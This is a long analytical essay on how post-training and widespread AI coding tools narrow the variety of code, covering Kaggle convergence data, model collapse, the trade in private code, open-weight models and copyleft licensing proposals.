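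Even on HumanEval, a narrower model had a practical disadvantage. With one attempt per problem, the Think version solved 87.7 per cent of the problems and the Instruct version 81.2 per cent. With 16 attempts, the Instruct version solved more, 98.2 per cent compared with 95.7 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think version's extra attempts being too similar to its first.

Reinforcement learning on its own reduced variety much less, but companies can't just skip the other stages, because models trained without them were less accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models that had only reinforcement learning answered 50 to 61 per cent correctly, compared with 93 per cent for the Think version. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety across all tasks, while those rewarded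 for working code kept 88 per cent.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in book reviews. The share of books that received almost entirely positive reviews was 2.8 per cent for human reviewers, 5.9 per cent for the base model Llama 2, and 82.1 per cent for the version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences. They did not make this comparison for code, but the base model's closeness to the human figure fits the idea that models learn the range first and lose it later.

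### How training can sharpen a preference

A simple calculation shows how post-training could unintentionally suppress an approach. Suppose a base model can read a settings file correctly in three ways, using a loop 60 per cent of the time, a ready-made library 30 per cent and small combined functions 10 per cent. These starting probabilities are denoted p₀.

Reinforcement learning often aims for a high average reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the training tries to maximise

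average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀),

where p stands for the new probabilities and KL is a standard measure of how far they have moved from the old ones. The best solution is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

so each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Now assume that the reward partly reflects how typical an answer is. This could happen if the people or models that judge answers prefer code that looks familiar. Suppose this part of the reward is α log p₀(y), which is higher for more common answers. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β, and

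p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, the training squares the probabilities. Squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The combined functions fall from one answer in ten to one in fifty, though nobody disliked them. If the three approaches had nothing in common, the Vendi score would fall from 2.45 to 1.81.

The effect is much larger when loops heavily outnumber combined functions. In the earlier example of 10,000 loops and 20 readers made of combined functions, a model that copied those proportions would give combined functions to about 2,000 people in every million, and the new library would add about 100. Squaring the odds of 20 to 10,000 gives 400 to 100 million, so only about 4 people in a million would get combined functions, and the new library would raise that to about 4.4. Squaring would therefore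 shrink the author's contribution to the default output by a factor of more than 200.

No one has measured how strongly the rewards for code favour typical answers, and squaring is only an illustration. But with any exponent above 1, rare approaches lose the largest proportion of their share, and the pluralist argument relies on those approaches. A library like this one is therefore very unlikely to change what people get when they simply ask for a settings reader, though it has a better chance when they ask for something different.

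A reward for correctness alone does not necessarily have this effect. If every correct program earns a reward of 1, the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β). Wrong programs become rarer, but the correct ones stay in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct programs earns the same reward.

In practice, the proportions can still shift, because the model may be less skilled at the rare approach and fail at it more often. If programs using the loop or the library succeeded 90 per cent of the time and those using the combined functions 60 per cent, the shares among correct programs would be 62, 31 and 7 per cent.

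The learning process can also favour common approaches that are no better. Suppose half of a model's attempts are wrong, and the correct half consists of 30 per cent loops, 15 per cent library calls and 5 per cent combined functions. The average reward is then 0.5. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each approach has a score, and one step of training changes that score by

share of attempts × (reward − average reward).

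The loop's score rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the score for combined functions rises by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, the loop goes from 6 times as common as the combined functions to about 6.8 times. Both approaches always earned the full reward, but the loop's score rose more because the model produced it more often. A large model is far more complicated, but the same tendency might help to explain why the Olmo models rewarded for working code lost some variety.

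### Training that keeps more variety

Some methods reverse part of the loss of variety. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model by repeatedly requesting something new. The model writes five solutions to a problem, seeing its earlier ones each time, and then trains on the results. Afterwards it gives more varied answers, even to ordinary requests made separately.

To check that the variety was more than superficial, the researchers compared the syntax trees of programs that passed the tests. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together. The average distance between trees, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.072 to 0.264 on an extended version of HumanEval and from 0.051 to 0.286 on an extended version of MBPP. The solutions used for training were more varied, at 0.325 to 0.453, so the model picked up only part of that variety. The model had written all of those training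 solutions itself, which is further evidence that models can write approaches they seldom offer.

*Beyond pass@k* (2026) changes the reward instead. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and the total reward is

R = R_correct + λ × R_diversity,

where λ (unrelated to the eigenvalues above) sets how much variety counts. Each program's credit for variety is the group's diversity score minus the score the group would have without that program.

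Suppose the diversity score is the share of pairs that are not near-copies, and a group contains three near-identical loops and one program made of combined functions. Three of the six pairs are not near-copies, so the score is 0.5. Removing the program made of combined functions would lower the score to 0, so that program earns a credit of 0.5. Removing one loop would leave two unlike pairs out of three and raise the score to about 0.67, so each loop gets a credit of about −0.17. The unusual program gains because it differs from the rest of its group. Correctness remains the main reward, which should discourage the model from writing strange programs that fail.

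Code can become more varied in wording without becoming much more varied in structure. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) trains a model with guidance from a teacher that is given both successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The trained model's programs scored nearly twice as high as a similar method's on the range of words and symbols within each program (0.052 against 0.027), but only 17% higher on structural difference between programs (0.129 against 0.110).

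Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take example answers from many models. They expect this to slow the loss of variety more than prevent it, since their two finished versions ended up with similar amounts of variety despite learning from different data. They think developers will have to change the training objective to keep more variety in the end, for example by requiring a minimum amount of randomness in the output during reinforcement learning.

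AI companies have a commercial reason to try such methods, because an agent that can test its own work is more likely to succeed if its second attempt differs from its first. But the agent normally shows the user only the first attempt that passes, which may be the loop. For the volunteer at the swimming club to benefit, the product would also have to show more than one working design, or ask which kind the club needs.

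## What shared AI tools do to the range of code people write

A model's narrow default output reduces the range of code in the world only if people keep it. Programmers can reject it, ask for something else or rewrite it by hand. Testing the Expression premise for society therefore requires comparing finished code by many people from before and after AI tools became common.

### Evidence from Kaggle

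*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 finished Python programs from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, and the most accurate predictions win. The programs came from 28,926 people, who published them for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

Burtch first looked at how programmers choose a seed, a number that programs using random numbers often set so that they produce the same sequence on every run. Programmers generally consider the choice unimportant, but many like 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9 per cent by May 2026.

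To see whether the trend had changed, Burtch used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

share = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃tP.

Here t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release (negative for earlier months), and P is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₁ is the monthly rise before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the monthly rise after it. Burtch's regression table gives 0.315 for β₁ and 0.918 for β₃, so the share rose by 0.315 percentage points a month before the release and by 0.315 + 0.918 = 1.233 points a month afterwards. The article's text gives the later monthly rise as 0.92, but the table's figures fit the data better. At 1.233 points a month, the share would rise from 42.5 to about 94 per cent over 42 months, close to the observed 91.9, while at 0.92 points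 a month it would reach only about 81.

Burtch then removed comments, hid the seeds, and compared whole programs in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, captures surface syntax. It describes each program by its words and symbols, and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain. The second captures the approach, using an embedding, which is a list of 1,024 numbers from a model built to find code by what it does.

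To check that the measures of syntax and approach differ, Burtch wrote 25 artificial programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. Two programs with the same method but different names were far apart in syntax (a distance of 0.75) but close in approach (0.03). When the methods differed and the names matched, the distance was 0.10 in syntax and 0.27 in approach.

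For each contest, Burtch calculated the average distance between submissions, as well as their effective rank, which is roughly the number of different ways in which they vary. Effective rank uses the Vendi score's formula, but each share is the part of the variation along one independent direction.

| Measure | Level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in syntax | 0.78 | −0.0017 | 0.005 |
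| Distance in approach | 0.56 | −0.0007 | 0.28 |
| Effective rank in syntax | 33.5 | −0.160 | below 0.001 |
| Effective rank in approach | 25.2 | +0.044 | 0.17 |

Syntax clearly converged. Burtch estimates that its effective rank fell from about 33 to 28 by May 2026. Neither measure of approach shows a statistically significant change in trend. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the underlying trend had stayed the same.

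Most of the convergence came from variable names, library names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge significantly. The most unusual submissions stayed about as unusual as before, while the more conventional ones became more similar.

An influx of beginners who relied on AI could have produced the same pattern even if no one else had changed how they worked. Burtch therefore repeated the analysis using only contestants who had published something before ChatGPT, and compared each person's later work with their earlier work. By the first half of 2026, their average distance from other contestants had fallen by 0.032 in syntax (p = 0.04) and by 0.002 in approach (p = 0.92).

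These results suggest that approaches converged less than syntax did, but they don't establish that approaches stayed equally varied. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly change in distance between approaches runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, which includes a decline as steep as the one in syntax. Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise comments written by AI. In contests where the share of submissions with such comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower in syntax and 0.009 lower in approach. The association with approach is about half as strong, but it is statistically significant (p = 0.028).

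### What people leave to the model

Burtch attributes the difference to what people delegate. A contestant may tell the model which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed or how to load the data. The choices people make themselves stay varied, while those they leave to the model converge on its defaults. This is an interpretation, since Burtch didn't observe anyone's prompts, but it fits the pattern in the components well. It also fits earlier research, cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), that found experienced developers who use agents keep control of the overall design.

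If the explanation is right, the settings library has a poor chance of staying in use, because hardly anyone who wants a settings reader will specify its style. An unusual algorithm has a better chance, because some people will care enough to request it.

The results may also look better on Kaggle than they would elsewhere. Contestants know a lot about the problem and can win by finding something their rivals missed. The volunteer at the swimming club has neither that knowledge nor that incentive, and may let the model choose the database, the required fields and the rules about who can see what. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where people have little reason to be different, and notes that users may also let a model choose the approach if they trust its judgment over their own.

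Agents extend this delegation because they can carry out a whole task from a short instruction. A human review could still catch an unsuitable default, but often nobody does one. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 pull requests by agents that projects had accepted in August 2026 or just before, all in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. For 56 per cent of them, nobody other than the author had reviewed the change.

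Convergence can do harm even when each person's choice is reasonable. In Kaggle contests, a public leaderboard shows scores on part of the test data, and the final ranking uses the hidden remainder. Burtch found that severe collective drops between the public and final results were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar submissions. Most of the differences in similarity between contests came from the tasks, so this isn't evidence that AI caused the drops, but it does show why a weakness shared by many submissions matters.

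### Naming styles and new libraries

Code on GitHub has become more uniform too, at least in how programmers name things. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) measured 27 features of names, such as their length and whether they take the form load_settings (snake case) or loadSettings (camel case). The average distance between Python repositories on these features was 19.7 per cent smaller for those created in the third quarter of 2025 than for those created in early 2023. Naming in the study's five other languages also became more uniform recently, though at different times and by different amounts.

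Repositories whose history mentioned an AI tool used longer names and followed the naming style already common in their language more often. In Python, 80.2 per cent of their function names used snake case, compared with 73.2 per cent in other repositories. The corresponding figures for camel case in Java were 85.6 and 77.8 per cent. Models thus seem to reinforce the most common naming style in each language, much as they reinforced the existing preference for 42.

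None of this proves that AI caused the change. A mention of a tool doesn't show that the tool wrote the code, and the researchers grouped repositories by creation date, although some of the code was written later. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models used snake case more than people did and that its use was growing in GitHub code, but some of these trends had begun before the models existed.

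Local naming habits have survived so far. Tamura and Tsugawa found that in five of the six languages, programmers who had worked together or shared collaborators still named things more alike than strangers did. A group can apparently keep its own conventions while the general range shrinks.

The concern for libraries is that the feedback loop described earlier would make it hard for new ones to attract users. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) also found that models tend to recommend well-established libraries. According to *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), models write working code less often with niche and emerging languages and frameworks (large libraries that set the structure of a program), so a programmer who chooses a new framework gets less help.

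This is evidence that new libraries are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't measure how many users they have lost. The little evidence from real projects is mixed. Library names were among the parts of Kaggle submissions that converged most. But in the study by Twist and Zhang, agents made 2,128 library additions to GitHub projects, which included 1,119 different libraries. Much of that variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects, and the study didn't report how many of the libraries were new.

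### How much public code AI writes

These habits can reach future models if companies train on code that today's models wrote. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report, more than 40 per cent of pull requests across GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 per cent in March. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure counts proposed changes, whatever their length, and covers only agents that GitHub could detect. GitHub's totals also generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and most companies can't train on those.

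Other counts are lower:

| Measure | Period | Share marked as AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests on GitHub | September 2026 | over 40% |
| Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Sample of 1,990 public pull requests | late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| Commits to widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Commits to 15 infrastructure projects | first half of 2026 | under 1% |

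The second and third rows come from Amplifying, whose two figures differ partly because they cover different sets of pull requests. The fourth comes from *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026), which searched the histories of 5,682 repositories for explicit signs that AI had helped with individual commits (recorded changes). The share of commits with such signs had been 0.48 per cent in August 2025. Ten repositories accounted for two-fifths of the marked commits over the year, and most of the active repositories had none. The last row is from the analyst firm RedMonk.

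All five figures are minimums because people can use AI without leaving a mark. Going by these figures, agents seem to have contributed much less so far to the software that many other programs depend on than to GitHub as a whole. This matters for training because some companies favour popular repositories, as the public recipes show.

Classifiers can look for unmarked AI code, but their results are less certain. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI had written over 30 per cent of American programmers' new Python functions on GitHub by the end of 2024. However, conventional human code can evidently look like a model's. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used detectors that flagged 82 per cent of one project's 2021 code as probably AI-written, before ChatGPT existed, and a smaller share of its 2025 code.

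### How a rare style can disappear

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when successive generations of models learn from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues, who named it in 2023, found that rare kinds of data tend to disappear first, which can happen by chance alone.

Suppose a training set contains 100 settings readers, of which 2 combine small functions. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new readers, which become the entire training set for the next model. Each new reader has a 2 per cent chance of using combined functions, so the chance that none of them does is

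0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If no reader uses the combined functions, that style is gone, because the next model has no example to learn from. If one reader uses it, the next model writes it only 1 per cent of the time, and it is more likely to vanish in the next round. Its share can also rise, since these changes are due to chance and no model in this example is biased towards the loop. Even so, the style has a slightly better than even chance of vanishing within five generations and about a 70 per cent chance within ten. If the process continues indefinitely, only one style survives, and there is a 98 per cent chance that it won't be the combined functions.

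Chance alone is slow to remove a rare style from a large collection. With 10,000 loops and 20 readers made of combined functions, the chance of losing the rarer style in one generation is about 2 in a billion. A preference for common answers can remove it much faster. If training squared the odds, as in the earlier illustration, the model would use combined functions about 4 times in a million, and a new set of 10,000 programs would have about a 96 per cent chance of containing none.

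The best protection is to keep human code in the training set. Suppose that half of every new set is the original human code, in which 2 per cent of the settings readers are written with combined functions. That style's share can never fall below 0.5 × 2 = 1 per cent, even if the models write only loops. If only a tenth of the set is human code, the minimum is 0.2 per cent. In experiments from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models got steadily worse when generated data replaced human data in each generation, but not when it was added to the human data and all earlier data was kept. Those experiments measured overall performance, so they don't rule out a rare style becoming too small a share of the data for a model to use it much.

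Developers can also deliberately generate varied solutions, or give human code more weight. Discarding generated programs that fail their tests prevents errors from building up, but it doesn't preserve the variety of coding styles.

Unlike in the example, people working on real repositories choose what to build, reject some of the model's suggestions and edit others. If Burtch's explanation is right, published AI-written code still contains many of the choices people specified, but lacks variety in the choices they left to the model.

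### What new human code is worth

Companies already have an enormous amount of code from before 2022, nearly all of it written by people. As long as they keep it, today's established styles are unlikely to disappear from training data. The settings library, published in 2023, adds one more example of a style already found in older Haskell and Scala code.

Models can't learn how to use a new tool from code written before it existed. If a new database library came out, almost all the evidence of how to use it well would come from the first projects that used it, and models that favour older libraries would be unlikely to write those projects unprompted. New human code is therefore most useful where it introduces something that current models don't know or seldom choose, and it adds little when it repeats a standard loop that a model could have written.

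Who made the decisions also matters more than who typed the code. Someone who tells an agent to build a settings reader from small combined functions, and rejects a loop when the agent offers one, publishes an example of the unusual style, while a programmer who accepts the agent's first version publishes another example of the default. A company that excluded all AI-assisted code from its training data would lose the unusual examples along with the default ones.

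Even a company that wanted to separate human-written from AI-written code would find it difficult. Many of the marks that Nesbitt counted are in commit messages, which a crawl doesn't collect if it takes only the latest files, as Hugging Face's did for The Stack v3. Filtering by date is easier, but it would exclude the new work that old code can't replace.

The supply of human-written open-source code may also shrink. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that people who use a library through an AI tool have less direct contact with the project, which reduces what its maintainers get back for their effort. Some maintainers may stop publishing, which would make each remaining human project more valuable to future models but give its author no more reason to continue.

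### More people who can publish

AI also brings in people who previously lacked the skill or time to write a program. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reports in *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026) that GitHub grew from 180 million users in September 2025 to more than 225 million in July 2026. It cites an estimate that only 36.5 million people worldwide write code for a living. Some people have several accounts, but many users must be students, hobbyists or people with other jobs.

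AI probably accounts for part of this growth, though GeekPark quotes GitHub as admitting earlier that it couldn't fully explain the increase. GitHub's *Octoverse* for 2025 counted 36.2 million new developers that year, nearly 80 per cent of whom used Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in their first week. According to Rojas, public contributions more than doubled to 2.5 billion in the year to September 2026, but agents made some of those, and the count doesn't show how many were useful or different.

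These newcomers could widen the range of published code in a way that the convergence figures miss. The Kaggle comparison covers people who are all solving the same problem, and Tamura and Tsugawa measured only names, so neither would detect a program written for a purpose that no software had served before. Suppose the volunteer builds a records system for a club in which many members have only one name, and tells the AI so. The result may look like every other AI-written program and still serve people whose names existing software rejects. Such programs would make surface style more uniform while adding variety to the values in the defaults, another of the layers described earlier.

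How much shared AI tools affect the range of code people write depends on what newcomers specify. *Who is using AI to code?* estimated that AI wrote 41 per cent of the code of programmers who had just joined GitHub, compared with 28 per cent for the most experienced. Beginners are also less likely to know which choices they are leaving to the model, but they know their own circumstances and can describe them in the request.

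Future models can learn from such programs only if people publish them. In 2025, 81.5 per cent of contributions on GitHub went to private repositories. The club's system might well be kept in one, especially if it contained the members' records. The volunteer could then share it safely only by separating the program from the data.

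## Who controls and profits from the models

If the volunteer publishes the club's program, an AI company can train a model on it for free and then charge the club to use the model. The company also decides whether to keep the program in its training set, what the model writes by default, and who may use the model. Critics argue that publishing code gives a few firms more power, even if it also makes their models more varied.

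### The objection premise by premise

The argument has four premises.

1. Supply: very many people write the code that models learn from.
2. Control: a few firms decide which code to keep, how to tune the model and who may use it.
3. Effect: those decisions largely determine how much of the variety in the code reaches users.
4. Standard: a pluralistic AI system needs many people to have a say in such decisions, as well as varied sources.

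If all four are true, publishing more code cannot make the system pluralistic, because it increases the supply without changing who is in control.

The first premise is plainly true. The experiments with Olmo 3 support the third, since post-training removed most of the base model's variety. For the second, the Open Source Initiative's *What should open source AI aspire to be?* records a talk in which Kasia Odrozek called every AI dataset a governance system, because somebody decides what to include and filter out. Odrozek quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on who decides ChatGPT's moral framework: "the person who can overrule these decisions is me." OpenAI also chooses how its models write programs, although Altman was not discussing code.

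The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because a programmer who only wants a wide choice of designs might be content with a single owner who provided it. But that owner could stop providing it at any time.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that public information can increase the concentration of power. Everyone can read it, but those better able to exploit it benefit more, and that ability probably depends on capital. Bot Populi, a website on digital politics, similarly argues that opening the digital commons to commercial use has helped create new concentrations of wealth.

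Public code increases a large firm's share of software output only if it helps the firm by a larger percentage than it helps smaller teams. Suppose a small team produces 2 units of software a year and a large firm produces 1,000. If public code raises everyone's output by half, the team reaches 3 and the firm 1,500. The firm gains far more units, but its share of the total stays the same. Vincent and colleagues expect the larger firm to gain by a greater percentage because a firm with more capital can act on more of what it learns, but they give no measurements.

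### One model or ten

Ten models are not necessarily more pluralistic than one. If everyone's code were divided randomly into tenths and a model trained on each, every model would be narrower than a single model trained on all the code. If only five repositories use some technique, at least five of the ten models would have no examples of it in their training data. The others would have fewer examples than the single model, so they would be less likely to learn it. Common approaches would appear in about the same proportions in each tenth, so the ten models would probably have similar defaults.

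Dividing the code by community would make the models differ more. One model might learn mainly from Haskell programmers and another from people who build accessible websites. But a club that wanted ideas from both groups would need to know which models to use, and neither model could easily combine those ideas.

The advantage of ten models lies in who controls them. Suppose any owner has a 30 per cent chance of filtering out the style of the settings library. With one owner, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody's model learns it. With ten owners who decide independently, the chance that all of them exclude it is

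0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. If one company owned all ten models, or if every owner copied the same filtering recipe, the chance would return to 30 per cent.

In practice, developers are not very independent of each other. In the same Open Source Initiative talk, Stefan Baack argued that open and closed systems have similar designs and methods of selecting data. One reason is that open projects copied the early work of companies such as OpenAI. For example, the dataset The Pile recreated the training data of GPT-3. This may help explain why pooling 24 models added so little range in the experiment by Jangra and Muresan.

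Ten independent owners who each train on everyone's code would be better for pluralism than either arrangement. Public code makes this possible, because one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. The practical obstacle is the cost of training.

### How far open-weight models answer the objection

Public code also trains open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sanfilippo's confidence in competition rests on these models. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of abilities was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

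The lag is longer on some tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A few months matter to a company competing to build the best coding agent, but hardly to a swimming club that needs a membership program, since a model from last spring can write one.

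An open-weight model lets people other than its developer make some of the decisions in the second premise. The developer still chooses the training code, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can tune the model further, as Kier and colleagues did to make a small model better at Pharo. Programmers who like small combined functions could similarly train a model to suggest such functions more often, without asking the company that made it. The company also can't take the model back from people who have downloaded it.

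Few organisations can train such a model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One advanced chip, running at a plausible 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 460 years to do this, so a developer needs thousands of chips. However, nearly matching a leading model some months later apparently takes much less computation than training the leading model did. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index about six months after GPT-5's release, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times higher.

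In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) pointed out that well-funded private companies had trained all the strongest and most popular open models. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, while OLMo 2-7B, from a non-profit institute, had 29,000. Tan, Vincent and colleagues also warned that Meta could stop releasing open models whenever it liked. In 2026, Epoch AI's data listed Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, which lets people use a model that runs on someone else's computers. If other companies did the same, people could keep using the open models they already had, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones.

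Tan and colleagues also stress that running a large model costs money and takes expertise, so many people use even open models through a commercial service. The barrier is lower for modest tasks. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

### What small teams gain

Coding models let small teams do work that once required a large staff, so the biggest firms may not always gain the most. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) describes how a programmer, Theo Browne, used agents to translate the TypeScript compiler, a large and complicated program, from one programming language to another. The new version passes nearly all of the compiler's tests. In another of Bleasel's examples, an employee of the database company Neon rebuilt the company's customer console in about half a day for around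 $100. Bleasel also cites Willison's argument that ordinary users can finally change their own software, as open source promised, because they can ask an agent to do it.

In the earlier comparison, tools like these might raise the small team's output from 2 to 6 and the large firm's from 1,000 to 1,500, which would increase the team's share. But large firms can rebuild other people's software too. Cloudflare, which runs a global network for websites, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a free framework whose maker, Vercel, earns money by hosting websites that use it. Cloudflare's agents now check Next.js for changes every day, so Cloudflare competes with Vercel while relying on its continuing work.

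If the small team uses a closed model, it also remains a customer of the model's owner. The owner can raise the price or withdraw the service, and the team has no say in the model's defaults.

### The market in private code

Some programmers might respond by keeping their code private. This could hurt open projects more than it hurts rich companies, which can buy private code.

Google has tried to buy code from Android developers. 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reproduces an email that invited selected developers to join a "confidential content offer pilot". Google offered to pay for the code behind their current apps, prototypes and abandoned projects. Developers would keep their intellectual property and could sell the same code to others. The email didn't name a price or mention AI, but it linked to a page about partnerships to improve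 Google's AI products.

In August 2026, Google also won an auction for the business data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt airline that had stopped flying. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Google bid $10 million and the AI recruiting company Mercor bid $7.5 million. A federal judge still had to approve the sale. Google told Axios that the data could help improve its products and AI models, and that a third party would first remove personal information. The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, according to Fortune (2026).

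Most of the data consists of emails and messages, but court documents cited by TechSpot also list 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines of custom software. Google bid no more than about 33 cents a line, even if it valued the rest of the data at nothing. If each line is ten tokens, the code is about 300 million tokens, or 0.006 per cent of The Stack v3's training set. The code is more valuable than its size suggests, because public repositories contain little of the software that runs an airline.

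Smaller sales are becoming common. According to press reports summarised in *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026), SimpleClosure, a company that shuts down failed startups, had handled nearly 100 sales of code and other internal data by April 2026 and more than 150 by October. Sellers typically received $10,000 to $100,000.

Withholding code from the public could backfire by widening a rich firm's lead over open projects. Suppose an open project trains on 100 units of public code, while a rich firm trains on the same 100 plus 20 it has bought. If some authors withdraw 10 of the public units and sell them to the firm, the open project has 90 units and the firm still has 120, so the firm's lead grows from 20 units to 30.

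Wealthy developers of open-weight models could also buy private code and release models trained on it, but they probably couldn't release the code itself. The main losers would therefore be projects like The Stack, which publish their data, and the researchers who rely on that data to study how training code affects a model.

### Projects that close

Vincent and colleagues predict that people who publish for the public good will stop if they come to believe that their work mainly strengthens private capital. Some projects have become less open in 2026, though not always for that reason.

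Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed its source code in April after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the reason, since attackers can now use AI to search public code for weaknesses. The company kept a hobbyist version open, but Bleasel notes that it lacks features such as team scheduling. Discourse, which makes forum software, rejected the security argument a few days later and stayed open source.

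Another worry is competition from AI-assisted copies. The drawing-software company tldraw suggested moving its tests into a private repository because an AI agent could use them to rebuild the product. Its founder later said the suggestion was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

Bleasel also reports that a growing number of maintainers refuse pull requests from outsiders, but gives no count. Anyone can still read these projects' code, and companies can still train on it. Unless the outsiders publish their own versions, though, these refusals reduce pluralism because fewer people's ideas get into each project.

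Public contributions on GitHub have kept rising, so there is no sign yet of a general retreat from publishing open-source code. But the total includes work by AI agents, and it could keep rising even if experienced authors whose work is hard to replace were leaving.

AI companies have also begun to buy open-source businesses. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes a tool for running JavaScript programs, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes popular Python tools. Either company could have copied the code for free, so Bleasel thinks they were paying for the staff. Astral's tools remain open source, but a company that owns both a model and the tools that model recommends has more influence over how people program.

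### Licences that would open the models

One proposed remedy would extend copyleft from software to models. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) describes a Contextual Copyleft AI licence. According to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, developers who trained a generative model on code under this licence would have to make the model's architecture and training data freely available.

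The licence depends on copyright. If a developer needs the author's permission to train on code, the author can require the developer to open the model in return. But American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, under the doctrine of fair use. If training is one of them, the developer can ignore the requirement. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) explains the same limit for Creative Commons licences, which can give people extra permissions but can't take away rights they already have. Shanklin and colleagues accept that their licence would work only if training is not fair use.

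DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reports that the proposed licence has no final text, and that courts have yet to decide whether a model counts as a work derived from its training data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, because copyright requires a human author. Ordinary copyleft relies on copyright in the software to bind each new user, so if the parameters aren't protected, it might be hard to hold people who receive a copy of the model to the licence's conditions.

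Even an enforceable licence might fail. A company could leave out the code, as Hugging Face does with GPL code, and it would lose almost nothing by omitting one library. The licence would then make the models slightly less varied without making any of them open. It would put real pressure on companies only if it covered a large body of code they needed, such as most of the code in a popular programming language.

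A company might also train on a rewritten version of copyleft code. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that identifies text encodings, rewrote it with Claude and replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. The original author objected. Bleasel reports that two open-source lawyers saw little basis for keeping the old licence, but no court has ruled.

Openness of this kind would help researchers and rival developers more than small clubs. A team with a model's architecture and training data but not its parameters would still have to pay to train it again. Shanklin and colleagues also acknowledge that open models are easier to misuse, so they want regulation alongside the licence.

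### Bargaining over code

Vincent and colleagues propose that the people who produce information should bargain as a group. A trusted organisation would hold many authors' work and negotiate with AI companies about payment, permitted uses and reporting. A company can do without one author's library, so a single author has no leverage. An organisation that represented most of the people who write in a popular programming language could make it hard for a company to refuse its terms.

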